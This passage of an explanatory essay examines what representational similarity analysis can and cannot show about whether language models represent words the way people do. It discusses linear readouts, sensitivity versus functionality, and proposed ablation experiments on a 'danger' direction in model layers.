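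*Contravariance Theory* argues the opposite, that hard tasks leave few possible solutions for networks. It considers two networks that solve the same task with no more units than they need. If a linear mapping turns one network's activity into the other's at two successive layers, and every unit in the earlier layer matters for the task, the two networks' units in that earlier layer must match one to one. The paper concludes from a second set of theorems that a linear match at the last layer implies a linear match at the earlier ones.

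The theorem could help explain why the language models in Schiekiera and colleagues' study agreed so well with each other, although similar training text is a simpler explanation. The theorem gives less reason to expect agreement with people, who don't learn by predicting the next word of a huge collection of text. Large language models may also be far from minimal. For rectified linear units, a common type, the theorem matches units only up to a change of scale. As the animal example shows, changing the scale of a dimension can turn a very low RSA score into a high one.

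### What geometry does determine

Geometry still matters. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) argue in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations* that it is important because it determines what a linear readout can extract. A linear readout is a weighted sum of a system's activity, which a single neuron or the next layer of a network could plausibly compute.

Ridge regression makes the reason clear. Suppose that a researcher wants to read a property such as danger from word vectors. Let *V* be the table of vectors, with one word per row and the mean vector subtracted, and let *y* be the words' danger ratings with their mean subtracted. The regression's predictions for those words are

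$$\hat y=G\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}y,\qquad G=VV^{\top}$$

where *λ* is the penalty on large weights and *I* is the identity matrix. The vectors enter only through *G*, the products between pairs of words, and the Euclidean distances are enough to calculate *G*. Two models with identical distances therefore give identical predictions for danger, concreteness or any other property, even if every number in their vectors is different.

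The geometry also determines how well a readout withstands noise, if the noise is equally strong in every direction. The two versions of the animal network give the same outputs only when there is no noise. Dangerous and harmless animals of the same size are 1 unit apart in the first version and 4 units apart in the stretched version. If each hidden value has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, these gaps are 2 and 8 standard deviations.

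This defence applies fully when two sets of distances are the same, but not when they are only moderately correlated. The model that recorded only what kind of thing each word names had a correlation of 0.71 with human judgements, yet no readout could recover a word's theme from it.

A low score can be more informative than a high one. If a model arranged words as people do, its score would be close to the noise ceiling. In Iordan and colleagues' study, BERT's last layer scored 0.42 for ten animals, when the ceiling was probably at least 0.97. This is strong evidence that the cosines in that layer don't match people's judgements of those animals. BERT may still contain the information, though, and reweighting or representational content analysis might reveal it.

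A model that predicts similarity judgements well is also useful whatever it represents. Researchers can use it to choose words for an experiment or to estimate ratings that would be too expensive to collect. For these purposes, its predictions only need to be accurate for the kinds of words and questions involved.

Grujičić and Illari, in *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics*, reach a similar view of models of vision. They argue that RSA can't establish that a network and a brain share a mechanism. One reason is that different distance measures pick out different aspects of the activity, and researchers rarely justify their choice of measure on theoretical grounds. They do see progress in prediction and control. In 2019, Bashivan and colleagues used a network to design images that drove chosen sites in monkeys' visual cortex beyond their usual maximum activity. The network was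 useful for controlling the brain's responses, though Grujičić and Illari don't think it explained how the brain recognises objects.

### Information present and information used

The conclusion of the argument, that the model represents what people represent, also depends on what "represents" means. In Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, the researchers separate four kinds of evidence that a brain response represents a feature. Their framework can be applied to a model's vectors as well:

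- Sensitivity: the response carries information about the feature.
- Specificity: the response varies mainly when the feature does.
- Invariance: other features don't affect the response.
- Functionality: the rest of the system uses the information.

They measure sensitivity as a proportion:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{I(s;r)}{H(s)}$$

Here *H*(*s*) is the uncertainty about the feature *s*, and *I*(*s*;*r*) is how much of it the response *r* removes. Suppose a list contains "rabbit", "mouse", "tiger" and "lion". Half the animals are dangerous, so the uncertainty about danger is one bit. A model that records only size removes all of it, because the dangerous animals are also the large ones. Its sensitivity to danger is therefore 1, although it doesn't record danger separately. Adding "snake" and "cow" would reveal this, because snakes can be small but dangerous and cows are large but not usually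 dangerous. Pohl and colleagues make the same point with apples, where a brain response to colour can look like a response to ripeness if all the ripe apples are red.

An RSA score can show that a model's vectors contain information about people's judgements, but not that the model uses it. For example, when Timkey and van Schijndel removed the few dimensions that dominated cosine similarity in GPT-2 and XLNet, the models' predictions hardly changed. Static vectors such as GloVe's are used only when another program reads them.

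Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen hold that calling activity a representation implies that the system uses the information in a way that contributes to behaviour. Researchers can test this by changing the activity and observing the effect on behaviour. Schiekiera and colleagues, whose own results are correlational, propose testing language models this way, by altering or removing particular internal activity and checking whether the models' word choices shift as expected.

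The animals suggest how an experiment could work. Suppose that a language model sees "rabbit", "snake" and "tiger" and picks "rabbit" as the odd one out. This would make sense if it was judging by danger, whereas judging by size would make "tiger" the odd one out. The researcher finds a direction *f* in one layer that separates dangerous animals from harmless ones, and removes it from every hidden vector *h*:

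$$h'=h-\frac{f\cdot h}{f\cdot f}\,f$$

If the model uses this direction to judge danger, it should now pick "tiger" more often, and its judgements of size should stay about the same. Removing other directions along which the vectors vary just as much should affect its choices less, which would rule out general damage as the explanation. The researcher could also give "rabbit" the same value as "tiger" along *f* and check whether the model starts to treat rabbits as dangerous.

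If removing the danger direction from a layer didn't change the model's choices, the model might not use the information in that layer, or it might have another copy elsewhere. A change would be better evidence that the model uses information about danger, but removing the direction can also remove information about correlated properties, such as being a predator.

Even if a model uses information about danger, it may not use the distances that RSA measures. To test whether it does, the researcher could stretch the danger direction instead of removing it. If later layers compare words by distance, doubling the spread of the words along that direction should make danger count for more in the model's choices. If later layers only distinguish dangerous animals from safe ones, the choices may hardly change, even though the RSA score changes.

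Researchers can't edit people's representations in this way, but they can change the question. They could have people and the model compare the same animals by danger, then by size, then by habitat, and build a matrix from each set of comparisons. A model could match one of these matrices by relying on a single correlated property. It would be much harder for such a model to match how people's judgements change between questions.
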